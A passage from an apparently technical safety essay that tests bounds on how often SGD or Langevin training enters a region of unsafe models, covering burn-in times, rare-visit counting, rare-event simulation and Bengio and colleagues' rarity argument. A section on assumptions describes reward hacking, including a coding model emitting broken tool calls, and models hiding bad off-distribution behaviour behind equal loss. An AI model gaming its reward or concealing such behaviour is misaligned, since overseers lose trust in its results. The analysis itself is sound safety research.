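| $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ | 0.13% | 41 |
| $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ | 0.0048% | 1.5 |
| long run | 0.0032% | 1 |

Oberman takes the probabilities as about 0.7 and $10^{-5}$ and rounds the rise to a factor of $10^5$, but the exact figures give a factor of about 24,000. If somebody stopped training at $t=0.69$, a safety argument based only on the stationary distribution would be wrong by that factor.

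This starting point is not unusual. In a bowl with 100 parameters and unit variance in each, a typical settled run is at distance 10 from the minimum. If we take the direction from the minimum to such a point as the first coordinate, a run that starts there has exactly the same first coordinate as Oberman's example, and its chance of being between 4 and 6 along that direction also rises to 75%.

Swelling can also happen to runs that start at the minimum. Take a bowl with 1,000 parameters, each with long-run variance $v$, and let the failure region be the shell where $|\theta|^2$ is between $450v$ and $550v$. Settled runs have $|\theta|^2$ near $1{,}000v$, and the long-run probability of being in the shell is below $10^{-32}$. But runs that start at the minimum have to cross the shell on their way out, and at $t = 0.35/m$ about 97% of them are inside it.

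Oberman's own high-dimensional calculation is less convincing as an example of danger. It starts from a Gaussian centred on the minimum and considers a slice of a shell of radius $R$, meaning the part of the shell that lies in certain directions. If $\sigma_0^2$ is the starting variance per coordinate, the probability of the slice can grow by a factor of

$$\exp\!\Big[\frac d2\,(u-1-\log u)\Big], \qquad u=\frac{R^2}{d\,\sigma_0^2} .$$

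For $u=2$ and $d=100$ this is about 4.6 million. However, this compares against the slice's probability at the start, not its long-run probability. With equal curvatures and a centred start, every direction stays equally likely, so the slice's probability can never exceed its share of directions. For a slice of the shell where settled runs are found, this share is nearly the same as the long-run probability. The slice's probability therefore starts near zero and rises to roughly its long-run level.

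Unequal curvatures weaken this protection. The slice's probability can then exceed its share of directions by a factor of up to $\kappa^{d/2}$, where $\kappa=L/m$, even if the starting variance is within the range of the long-run variances. With 1,000 parameters and a largest curvature 10% above the smallest, the factor can reach $5\times10^{20}$.

### How long the burn-in lasts

The burn-in contains $\log(1/\pi(A))$, so the rarer the region, the later the bound takes effect. Substituting $\pi(A)=Ke^{-cd/2}$ gives

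$$t_\star = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\chi_0^2}{K}+\frac{c}{4m}\,d .$$

For a model with a billion parameters and $c=m=1$, the second term alone is $2.5\times10^8$ units of time. At $\eta=0.001$, that is $2.5\times10^{11}$ steps, 250,000 times as long as the million-step runs of Sadrtdinov and colleagues. The first term may add a similar amount, because $\log\chi_0^2$ can grow in proportion to $d$.

For strongly convex losses, a better proof reduces the burn-in to order $\log d$, even when the bound ignores the region's shape. Oberman considers order $d$ unavoidable for such a bound, but the large swelling factors only show how high the probability can rise and don't determine how long it stays there.

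It uses the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that give increasing weight to places where $r_t$ is large:

$$R_q(t)=\frac{1}{q-1}\log\int r_t^{\,q}\,d\pi .$$

For $q=2$ this is $\log(1+\chi_t^2)$, where $\chi_t^2$ is the chi-squared divergence at time $t$. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A)\le e^{(1-1/q)R_q(t)}\;\pi(A)^{1-1/q} .$$

If $q$ is large, the power of $\pi(A)$ is nearly 1, so it remains to show that $R_q$ becomes small quickly.

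Strongly convex losses satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than the Poincaré inequality. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, set out two consequences. In the time units used here, $R_2$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$, so it falls from its starting value to 1 within $\log R_2(0)/m$. The other consequence is hypercontractivity: after a further time of $\log(q-1)/(2m)$, the quantity $(1-1/q)R_q$ is at most half the value that $R_2$ had reached. Choosing $q = 1+\log(1/\pi(A))$ then gives

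$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A)\le e^{1.5}\,\pi(A)\approx 4.5\,\pi(A) \quad\text{for all}\quad t\ \ge\ \frac1m\Big[\log R_2(0)+\tfrac12\log\log\frac{1}{\pi(A)}\Big] .$$

For the same billion-parameter model, with $R_2(0)=10^9$ and $\pi(A)=e^{-d/2}$, this takes about 31 units of time, or 31,000 steps instead of $2.5\times10^{11}$.

The one-parameter example shows the same improvement on a smaller scale. With the clock starting at $t=\log 2$, Oberman's bound guarantees that the probability is at most twice its long-run value from $t\approx15.9$ onward, while the log-Sobolev argument guarantees at most 4.5 times that value from $t\approx4.9$ onward. The actual probability falls below twice its long-run value at $t\approx4.1$.

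*Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* (2023) explains why the two inequalities differ so much. A spectral gap makes $\chi^2$ shrink exponentially, whereas if $R_2$ shrinks exponentially, then $\chi^2 = e^{R_2}-1$ shrinks doubly exponentially while it is large. *Rapid mixing for Gibbs measures in Riemannian manifolds* (2026) notes that both inequalities make the distance to the Gibbs distribution decay exponentially, but the log-Sobolev bound has an exponentially smaller factor in front.

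Once the dependence on $d$ is only logarithmic, the main obstacle is the smallest curvature $m$. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports every curvature of five trained recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters each. The largest was typically about 10.8, and the rest fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions. At $\eta=0.001$, even the improved burn-in takes about a trillion steps if $m$ is about $10^{-8}$, compared with about 1.2 million if weight decay raises $m$ to 0.01.

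Such a spread of curvatures also makes the energy bound too weak to be useful, because its threshold is proportional to $L/m$. For the bound to help, the failure region would have to start about a billion times as high above the minimum as with equal curvatures.

### A ceiling that holds at all times

A different bound needs no burn-in. Let $M$ be the largest value of the starting ratio $r_0$ anywhere. Under Langevin dynamics, the ratio $r_t$ at any point is an average of starting ratios, so it can never exceed $M$. Therefore

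$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A)\le M\,\pi(A) \quad\text{at every time } t .$$

Oberman combines this with the time-dependent bound and uses whichever is lower. The ceiling is the better of the two until about $\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{1}{(M-1)\,\pi(A)}$.

The difficulty is finding a training run with a modest $M$. A run from a fixed starting point has infinite $M$, which is why the swelling example escapes the ceiling. In a bowl with long-run variance $v$ per coordinate, runs that start from a Gaussian centred on the minimum with a smaller variance $v_0$ have $M=(v/v_0)^{d/2}$. This is exponential in $d$, but so is the smallness of $\pi(A)$ when $\pi(A)\le Ke^{-cd/2}$. The ceiling becomes

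$$K\exp\!\Big[-\frac d2\Big(c-\log\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)\Big] .$$

With $c=1$, it remains exponentially small as long as the starting variance is more than 37% of the long-run variance.

If the starting Gaussian is centred at a distance $D$ from the minimum, $M$ is multiplied by a further $\exp[D^2/(2(v-v_0))]$. Suppose $v_0=v/2$ and the centre is as far out as a typical settled run, so $D^2=dv$. The extra factor is then $e^d$, which more than cancels an equilibrium bound of $e^{-d/2}$. The ceiling is therefore useful for a short stretch of further training from an ensemble of nearly settled models, but not for training from scratch.

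### The local relaxation rate

The rate $m$ in the time-dependent bound is the slowest rate in the whole system, and some regions settle faster. Oberman defines a local relaxation rate for each region. Decompose the function $1_A-\pi(A)$ into the modes of the Fokker–Planck equation, each of which decays at its own exponential rate. The local rate $\lambda_A$ is the slowest rate among the modes that actually occur in this decomposition. It is at least $m$, and it can replace $m$ in the bound:

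$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A) \le \pi(A)\Big(1+\sqrt{\chi_0^2/\pi(A)}\;e^{-\lambda_A t}\Big) .$$

(A simpler definition would restrict the Poincaré inequality to this one function, but a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has an infinite squared slope.)

For a bowl with equal curvatures $m$, the modes decay at rates $m$, $2m$, $3m$ and so on. The slowest ones are the coordinates themselves, which describe how the average position of the runs returns to the minimum. Oberman works out three kinds of region:

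- **A ball around the minimum.** The ball is symmetric, so a displacement of the average to one side cancels against the other side. The slowest modes drop out, and $\lambda_A=2m$.
- **A ball far out in the tail.** The slowest modes do occur, so strictly $\lambda_A=m$. Their share is very small, though, and the probability settles at rate $2m$ for a time that grows with the square of the distance to the ball.
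- **A slice of the shell where settled runs live.** The slowest modes have a substantial share because the slice lies on one side of the minimum. The rate is $m$, and knowing the shape brings no improvement.

Oberman assumes that the minimum is safe, so the ball around it can't be a failure region. But the result extends to any region that is symmetric about the minimum, so the probability of being in such a region settles at rate $2m$ or faster.

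For the tail ball, the two-rate bound replaces $e^{-mt}$ with $\omega e^{-mt}+e^{-2mt}$, where $\omega^2$ is the fraction of the variance of $1_A$ that comes from the slowest modes. The interval from 4 to 6 in the one-parameter example is a tail ball with centre 5 and radius 1. Its $\omega$ is about 0.024, so the burn-in after $t=\log 2$ drops from 15.2 to 11.5.

A faster local rate shortens the overshoot but does not prevent it. Oberman concludes that only isolation of the region rules out a large overshoot, and treats the interval [4, 6] as a shell slice that isn't isolated. But the interval also fits the definition of a tail ball, and its probability still rises 24,000-fold. The shell between $450v$ and $550v$ is symmetric, so it settles at rate $2m$ or faster, but 97% of runs are in it at one moment. Whether the probability overshoots depends on where the runs start and which way they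 travel, and $\lambda_A$ contains no information about either.

### Discrete steps

These bounds are for continuous time. Langevin Monte Carlo, the discrete-time version, has a slightly different stationary distribution, and the small differences in each coordinate add up in high dimensions. For a bowl with curvature $m$, Vempala and Wibisono's formula gives about $d\,\eta^2m^2/8$ for the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the discrete stationary distribution and the Gibbs distribution. With a billion parameters, $\eta=0.001$ and $m=1$, the variance in each coordinate is off by only 0.05%, but the divergence is 125.

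Oberman carries the bound over to discrete steps as

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_k\in A)\le\pi(A)+\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\pi(A)} ,$$

where $\varepsilon_k^2$ is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence after $k$ steps. In this example $\varepsilon_k$ never falls below about $e^{62}$. If $\pi(A)$ is one in a million, the bound is useless at every step. If $\pi(A)=e^{-d/2}$, it remains extremely small, but the square root halves the exponent.

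The ceiling $M\pi(A)$ does not carry over either, because its proof requires the steps to leave $\pi$ unchanged. It holds for the Metropolis-adjusted version, which accepts or rejects each step at random in a way that makes $\pi$ exactly stationary, but ordinary training has no such test. For a bowl, it is easier to replace $\pi$ with the discrete stationary distribution, which is also a Gaussian. For a general loss, that distribution has no known formula.

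### The assumptions behind the bounds

Oberman lists three assumptions as the main limitations: the noise is equal in every direction, the loss has one basin, and unsafe models have a visibly higher loss.

Besides changing the constants, unequal noise generally invalidates the Gibbs formula for $\pi$, and a stationary distribution with circulating currents lacks the symmetry that the proof uses. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) identifies a further problem when the curvature varies between minibatches. In a one-parameter bowl with average curvature $\lambda$, let $\Gamma$ be the variance of the minibatch curvature. The diffusion has a finite long-run variance if $\eta\Gamma<2\lambda$, but SGD has one only if $\eta\Gamma<\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.5$ and $\Gamma=3.5$, the variance of the diffusion stays finite while that of SGD grows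 exponentially, so a bound on $\pi(A)$ from the diffusion would describe an equilibrium that SGD never reaches.

Ignashin and colleagues also tested vision and language models. They saw a clear separation between steep directions, where the spread of the weights stays limited, and nearly flat ones, where it keeps growing over the period they observed. The assumption that $m$ is positive and large enough to matter fails in the flat directions.

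The assumption of a single basin fails more clearly in large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvatures of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and finds very large negative ones. A strongly convex loss has no negative curvature, so even one such direction violates the assumption. The evidence about the training loss is only indirect, because the model's training data are not public and the measurement used a small public text dataset instead. But researchers don't expect a deep network's loss to be convex in its weights anyway.

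For safety, the energy gap is the most important of the three, but there may be no gap between a good model and a bad one. Suppose two models give the same answers on all the training data, but one of them behaves badly on inputs that never occur there. They have the same loss and therefore the same Gibbs density. Oberman remarks that Langevin dynamics depend only on the loss, and that this rules out hidden objectives and reward hacking. Such a training process does have no goal beyond the loss, but the trained model may still behave as if it had one.

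Reward hacking is worse because the failure itself lowers the loss. If $f$ is the negative of a reward and a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, its loss is lower and its Gibbs density is exponentially higher. Cursor's coding model, for example, emitted broken tool calls, and following the reward more faithfully would not have prevented this.

A restriction on the loss itself could exclude these failures. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety case that motivated Oberman's paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that training never reward a model for the consequences of deploying its predictions. They describe this as a strong requirement that is difficult to test or certify from a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in the world violates this requirement, whether or not the noise is Langevin.

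### What survives without convexity

The ceiling does not require convexity, and the time-dependent bound uses strong convexity only to obtain the Poincaré inequality. If the Gibbs distribution satisfies that inequality without strong convexity, with a rate $\lambda_P$ in place of $m$, the time-dependent bound and its version with a local rate still hold.

*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of distribution that satisfy a Poincaré inequality. They include the Gibbs distribution of any convex loss for which it exists, the Gibbs distribution of a loss that is strongly convex only far from the origin, and any distribution with bounded support after Gaussian noise is added.

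The inequality also survives bounded changes to the loss. If $f=f_0+b$, where $f_0$ is strongly convex with constant $m$ and $b$ varies by at most $\delta$ between its lowest and highest values, then

$$\lambda_P\ \ge\ m\,e^{-2\delta/(\eta s^2)} .$$

The bump $b$ can create extra basins, but a larger bump weakens the guarantee. At $\eta s^2=0.001$, a bump of 0.01 reduces the guaranteed rate by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and increases the bound on the equilibrium probability by the same factor. As in the bound of Raginsky and colleagues, barriers make the guaranteed burn-in generally at least as long as the time runs take to move between basins.

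Whether the burn-in also grows with $d$ depends on which inequality holds. Chewi and colleagues show that the time Langevin dynamics need to approach equilibrium is proportional to the starting divergence $R_2(0)$ under a Poincaré inequality, but only to its logarithm under a log-Sobolev inequality. Since $R_2(0)$ is typically of order $d$, the Poincaré inequality alone gives a burn-in of order $d$. A log-Sobolev inequality still holds after a bounded change to the loss, though its constant worsens by the same exponential factor, so the burn-in for a strongly convex loss with a small bump still grows only with the logarithm of $R_2(0)$.

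*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) also gives a guarantee that doesn't require the run to reach equilibrium, for wide networks that start from random Gaussian weights. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds if the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the height above the minimum, so the loss has no traps or plateaus above its lowest value. Unlike strong convexity, the condition allows flat valleys. The theorem needs it only in a neighbourhood of the starting point. Suppose the noise level shrinks like $1/d$. Then for any chosen distance and any probability below 1, if the network is wide enough, there is a time $T$ at which the loss is within that distance of the minimum with at least that probability.

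This gives a bound on the failure probability if there is an energy gap, meaning that every unsafe model has a loss at least $\Delta$ above the minimum. A run whose loss is less than $\Delta$ above the minimum is then outside the failure region. The bound falls only in proportion to the noise level, so it is not exponentially small, and it does not cover unsafe models that lie in the same flat valley as safe ones.

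For a network with many basins, a more practical approach is to treat the current basin separately. Suppose the loss is strongly convex inside a region $\Omega$ that contains the run. Replace the loss outside $\Omega$ with one that makes the whole function strongly convex, and let a second, imaginary run follow the new loss with the same noise. The two runs are identical until they leave $\Omega$, so

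$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A)\ \le\ \mathbb{P}(\tilde\theta_t\in A)+\mathbb{P}(\tau\le t) ,$$

where $\tilde\theta_t$ is the imaginary run and $\tau$ is the exit time from $\Omega$. Oberman's bounds and the log-Sobolev improvement apply to the first term on the right.

The second term, the chance of leaving the basin, is likely to be the larger one in practice. In the earlier example with a barrier of 0.5 and $\eta=0.05$, it was at least 1.6 in a million over 100,000 steps. No bound of this form can be lower than that, however many parameters the model has and however small its failure region is.

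## Counting visits over a long run

The bounds on occupancy do not determine how many runs ever enter the failure region $A$. Suppose a developer makes a million training runs of a million steps each, and at every step exactly one of them is in $A$, so the occupancy is always $10^{-6}$. If it is always the same run, the chance that a run ever enters $A$ is one in a million. If the runs take turns, spending one step each in $A$, every run enters.

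The simplest way to get from occupancy to entry is the union bound, which adds up the chances over all the steps:

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_A\le N)\ \le\ \sum_{k=0}^{N}\mathbb{P}(\theta_k\in A) .$$

At an occupancy of $10^{-6}$, this bound reaches 1 after a million steps and is useless from then on. It is loose because it counts a visit of 1,000 steps 1,000 times. The looseness doesn't matter if the occupancy is extremely small. In the earlier example where a settled run had an occupancy below $e^{-857}$, the chance of entering the region is still below $10^{-350}$ even over $10^{15}$ further steps.

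### Why a long enough run enters

If a chain has a unique stationary distribution $\pi$ and $\pi(A)>0$, then for almost every starting point, the share of time a run spends in $A$ approaches $\pi(A)$. *Boost your favorite Markov Chain Monte Carlo sampler using Kac's theorem* (Douc, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) proves this without further conditions on the chain. A run that never entered $A$ would have a share of zero, so the run enters $A$ with probability 1. The same argument applies from any later step, so the run also keeps returning to $A$.

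This result gives no time scale. *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) bounds the time for training with added Gaussian noise to come within a chosen distance of any chosen point. The loss keeps pulling the run back to a bounded region, and from there the noise always has some chance of carrying it close to the point. That chance is roughly the probability that a Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates lands in a small ball, so the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with $d$.

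A run can avoid entering $A$ if its noise shrinks fast enough. On the bowl $\theta^2/2$, Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of added noise as the step size $\eta$ shrinks towards zero. With noise of size $\sqrt\eta$ per step, the parameter keeps a variance of 1/2, while with noise of size $\eta$ it converges to the minimum. SGD's own noise has size $\eta$, so an SGD run whose step size decays to zero may never enter $A$.

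### Return times and visit rates

Kac's formula gives the average time between one step in $A$ and the next in a settled run as exactly $1/\pi(A)$. *Exact encounter times for many random walkers on regular and complex networks* (2009) gives a simple derivation that marks every step in $A$ with a 1 and every other step with a 0. A long run of $N$ steps has about $N\pi(A)$ ones and $N(1-\pi(A))$ zeros, so consecutive ones have an average of $(1-\pi(A))/\pi(A)$ zeros between them. Adding 1 for the step back into $A$ gives $1/\pi(A)$.

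With an occupancy of $10^{-6}$, the mean return time is a million steps. But if visits last 1,000 steps on average, 999 of every 1,000 returns take a single step, because the run is still in $A$. The remaining return must take about a billion steps to bring the mean up to a million, and this is the typical wait between visits.

If $\ell$ is the mean length of a visit, the ones come in blocks of average length $\ell$, so

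$$\text{visits per step} = \frac{\pi(A)}{\ell} .$$

The stationary distribution does not determine $\ell$. If a chain skips 99% of its moves at random and stays where it is instead, its stationary distribution is unchanged, but on average its visits last 100 times as long and come 100 times less often. Lestang, Ragone and colleagues (2017) likewise stress in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* that the waiting time for a rare event depends on the whole path, not just on the stationary probability.

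If a run forgets each visit long before the next one, the number of visits is approximately Poisson, meaning that visits occur independently at a constant rate. For a run that starts outside $A$, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_A\le N)\ \approx\ 1-e^{-N\pi(A)/\ell} .$$

For an occupancy of $10^{-6}$ and visits of 1,000 steps, the rate is one visit per billion steps:

| Steps | Expected visits | Chance of at least one visit |
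|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

If each visit lasted only one step, a million steps would already give a 63% chance.

Whether the Poisson law holds depends on what counts as one visit. Lestang and colleagues simulated an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the model of a run in a bowl, and recorded when it exceeded a level 3.5 standard deviations from the centre. Most gaps between crossings were very short, because the process jittered back and forth across the level. Once they discarded gaps shorter than the correlation time, the rest followed the exponential distribution of a Poisson process. For a training run, a cluster of crossings should therefore count as one visit, and $\ell$ should be the total time spent in $A$ during the cluster.

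We can also tighten the union bound without assuming a Poisson law. Surround $A$ with a larger region $A'$, for instance by lowering the threshold of the alarm function. Let $g$ be the smallest expected number of steps that a run spends in $A'$ during the $m$ steps after it enters $A$, whatever the point of entry. Every run that enters $A$ by step $N$ then adds at least $g$ steps on average to the time spent in $A'$, so

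$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_A\le N)\ \le\ \frac1g\sum_{k=0}^{N+m}\mathbb{P}(\theta_k\in A') .$$

If $A'$ has an occupancy of $10^{-6}$, $m$ is 10,000 and $g$ is 1,000, the bound for a million steps is 0.101%. The margin around $A$ matters because a run that barely enters $A$ could leave on the next step. A wider margin increases $g$, but it also increases the occupancy that has to be bounded.

### Passing visits and traps

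The visits considered so far end by themselves within a short time, but a failure region can also be a trap, such as a deep basin. Suppose runs enter a trap at the same rate of one per billion steps but stay for $10^{12}$ steps on average. In the long run, they spend 99.9% of their steps in the trap, although a million-step run still has only a 0.1% chance of entering it. The stationary distribution therefore greatly overstates the danger to a run of realistic length, whereas for short visits it understates the chance of ever entering the region.

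The two cases look very different to someone who sees only part of the training. The table gives the probabilities for million-step runs that start outside $A$.

| Event | Visits of 1,000 steps | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| The final model is unsafe | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| A checkpoint chosen at random is unsafe | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| The run ever enters | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one of 10,000 runs ends unsafe | 1% | 99.995% |
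| At least one of 10,000 runs ever enters | 99.995% | 99.995% |

If only the final model can do harm, only the first row matters. A trap is then far more dangerous than a region that runs visit briefly and leave, because a run that enters a trap will almost certainly still be there at the end.

Testing checkpoints is a poor way to detect passing visits. If visit lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000 steps, tests every 1,000 steps detect 63% of visits, and tests every 10,000 steps detect 10%. Tests at either interval would almost certainly detect a run stuck in a trap.

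The total number of steps across parallel runs determines the number of visits. A laboratory that trains 10,000 settled models at once should expect its first visit after about 100,000 steps per model, instead of the billion expected for a single model. Lelièvre's *Accelerated dynamics* (2018) implies that the first failure should be as likely to be of any given type as in a single long run. These results require the runs to be independent. If the runs share a flawed reward, many of them may fail together. The chance that at least one fails is then much lower than the table suggests, but many more fail when any do.

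For a model that keeps learning while people use it, the chance of ever entering keeps rising. At a million steps a day and one visit per billion steps, it reaches 31% in the first year. (If the data or the reward change, the visit rate changes too, and the expected number of visits is the sum of the rates over time.)

Some visits end by themselves but still change the run permanently. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study sudden rises in the loss of a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden units, trained on one example at a time to output zero. Until the output becomes very large, a step on an example with input $s$ multiplies it by about $1-\eta\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ measures the curvature. If some examples enlarge the output but the average effect is to shrink it, a large spike has a probability of about $(n/\eta)^{-\vartheta/2}$, where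 $\vartheta$ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\,|1-\eta\lambda s^2|^{\vartheta}=1 .$$

This is the same equation that gives the tail of a Kesten process. The chance of a spike falls only as a power of the width $n$, so it is far larger than the exponentially small probabilities that large-deviation theory often gives. In one example it is still about 25% at $n=10^{12}$. The spike then lowers the curvature, perhaps enough to prevent further spikes. Such visits don't occur at a constant rate, so neither $\pi(A)/\ell$ nor the Poisson law applies to them.

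### What hitting-time theorems can show

Zhang, Liang and Charikar bound the time that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics takes to reach a chosen target set $U$ in a bounded parameter space $K$. They start the run from a uniformly random point and let $\mu$ be the Gibbs distribution. Their bound depends on the restricted Cheeger constant,

$$\mathcal{C}=\liminf_{\varepsilon\to0}\ \inf_{S\subset K\setminus U}\ \frac{\mu(S_\varepsilon)-\mu(S)}{\varepsilon\,\mu(S)} ,$$

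where $S_\varepsilon$ is $S$ together with all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The fraction compares the probability near the surface of $S$ with the probability inside, so a small value means that the space outside the target contains a set that is hard to leave. For a small enough step size, the run comes close to $U$ with high probability within $M/\min\{1,\mathcal C\}^4$ steps, where $M$ is polynomial in the number of parameters and the other settings.

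The time to reach $U$ can be polynomial even if the time to reach equilibrium is exponential. To reach equilibrium, the run must cross the barriers between basins, but if $U$ contains every approximate local minimum, the run only has to reach one of them to enter $U$. Chen and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by tracking the loss directly. Under suitable conditions, their bound on the time to reach some point with a small gradient doesn't depend on $d$, whereas their bound for reaching a particular point is exponential.

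These theorems guarantee that a run reaches the target by a certain time, but a safety argument needs a guarantee that the run doesn't reach $A$ before training ends. A short time bound for a failure region would be a warning, but a long one wouldn't be reassuring, because the run could still arrive much earlier.

The bound is also extremely loose for small regions. If we take $S$ to be everything outside $A$, the constant $\mathcal C$ can be no larger than about the probability per unit of thickness at the edge of $A$. If that value is $10^{-6}$, the bound is at least $10^{24}M$ steps. When $U$ contains both safe and unsafe minima, the theorem doesn't determine which kind the run reaches. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their extension of the result from the training loss to the loss on new data excludes models with so many parameters that the training loss falls far below the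 loss on new data.

### Estimating a rare visit by simulation

Without a useful bound, a developer can estimate the chance $p$ that a run enters $A$ by simulation. With $n$ independent runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a 10% error requires about $100/p$ runs. For the 0.1% example, that is 100,000 runs of a million steps each. If the developer only wants to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.1%, about 3,000 runs without a visit are enough.

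Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. The developer shifts the noise towards $A$ and gives each run a weight equal to its probability under ordinary training divided by its probability under the altered training. If the noise is Gaussian and the shift at step $k$ is $u_k$, the weight is

$$\prod_k \exp\!\Big(-\frac{u_k\cdot Z_k}{s^2}+\frac{|u_k|^2}{2s^2}\Big) .$$

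The estimate of $p$ is the average weight over all runs, where runs that never enter the region count as zero. For minibatch noise, one could instead draw some examples more often than usual and weight each run by the ratio of the sampling probabilities.

A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 5 standard deviations with probability $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Estimating this probability within 10% takes about 350 million ordinary samples, but only about 570 if we shift the mean up by 5 standard deviations and reweight the samples to correct for the shift.

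The same example shows how importance sampling can fail. Suppose values below −5 are also unsafe. The shifted samples will practically never land there, so the estimate settles at half the true probability while its apparent error stays small. If a sample did land there, its weight would be above $10^{16}$ and would distort the average. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) states that a badly chosen importance sampler can be much worse than plain repetition. For a neural network, the estimate can leave out a route into the failure region that nobody thought of, with no sign that anything is missing.

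Multilevel splitting leaves the training noise alone. The developer chooses a score $\phi(\theta)$ that rises as a run gets closer to $A$, and a series of levels $L_1<\dots<L_K$, the last of which marks the edge of $A$. As *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes, when a run reaches a level, the simulation copies it into several runs that share its past but draw new noise from then on. The probability of entering is the product

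$$p=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}(\text{reach } L_j\mid \text{reach } L_{j-1}) ,$$

where every run counts as having reached $L_0$. A chance of one in a million can be split into six stages with a chance of 1/10 each. If the stages were independent, 5,400 runs per stage would give an error of 10%, or about 32,000 runs in total instead of 100 million. For the 0.1% example, the saving is only from 100,000 runs to about 8,000.

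Splitting depends on a good score. According to *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (2022), the ideal score is close to the quantity these methods try to estimate, the chance of reaching the target from each point. If the alarm function stays flat until the unsafe behaviour appears, the last stage is nearly as rare as the whole event. A misleading score can also fill the simulation with copies of runs that won't enter $A$, while runs that would have entered it get no copies.

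Lestang and colleagues' version of splitting also avoids simulating the full wait. It estimates the chance $q$ of a visit within a block of $T$ steps, where $T$ is much longer than the correlation time but much shorter than the mean wait. Under the Poisson law, the mean wait is then $-T/\log(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.0001 for blocks of 100,000 steps, the mean wait is about a billion steps. When the method is applied to training, the blocks must start from settled models.

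No published work appears to use these methods to estimate how often SGD enters a failure region. The closest is *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (Mair, Rose and Garrahan, 2022), which looks for rare good trajectories. The method starts from a random walk through parameter space, gives more weight to paths with a low total loss, and uses the models along such a path as an ensemble. The paper applies it to classifying handwritten digits, and *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (2023) adapts it to minibatches. The random walk ignores the gradient, so its path probabilities differ from those of SGD.

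Rare-event methods are more common for trained models, where the randomness lies in the inputs or outputs and one sample takes far less compute than a training run. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used splitting to estimate how often networks make errors on randomly perturbed inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling beat random sampling for outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes a model's weights to make a rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repeated sampling in the settings where the results were easiest to verify. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*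 (2026) instead shifts computation towards promising partial responses. *SCARCE* (2026) learns from data how to rank samples, which removed a systematic overcount by traditional splitting in a test on misclassified digits.

Splitting needs a score that changes gradually as a training run approaches failure, and these methods could supply it. A checkpoint that gives an unsafe answer once in $10^8$ attempts looks the same in ordinary tests as one that does so once in $10^{12}$. An estimate of the probability of an unsafe answer could show a run moving towards the failure region well before the behaviour becomes common enough to see.

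## Whether unsafe models are rare in weight space

Oberman's bounds are small only if the failure region fills a tiny share of the space in which training moves, or if the models in it fit the data clearly worse than typical ones. Bengio and colleagues argue for a version of the first condition. They claim that among models with equal loss, dangerous ones are extremely rare, and that the right kind of training doesn't steer toward them. Measurements in real networks bear on parts of this claim and so far give it limited support.

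### The argument from coordinated errors

The argument concerns a proposed system called a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements about the world. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a prior. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering.

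A harm that takes many steps can only happen if the Predictor repeatedly underestimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The Predictor has to underestimate the risk at all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors at a given loss make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the dangerous fraction is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

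The theorem divides the possible losses into narrow bands. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of Predictors at initialisation, $\nu_t$ their distribution after $t$ training steps, and $A$ the dangerous set. Two numbers matter. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous fraction in any band $B$ at initialisation, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can increase that fraction:

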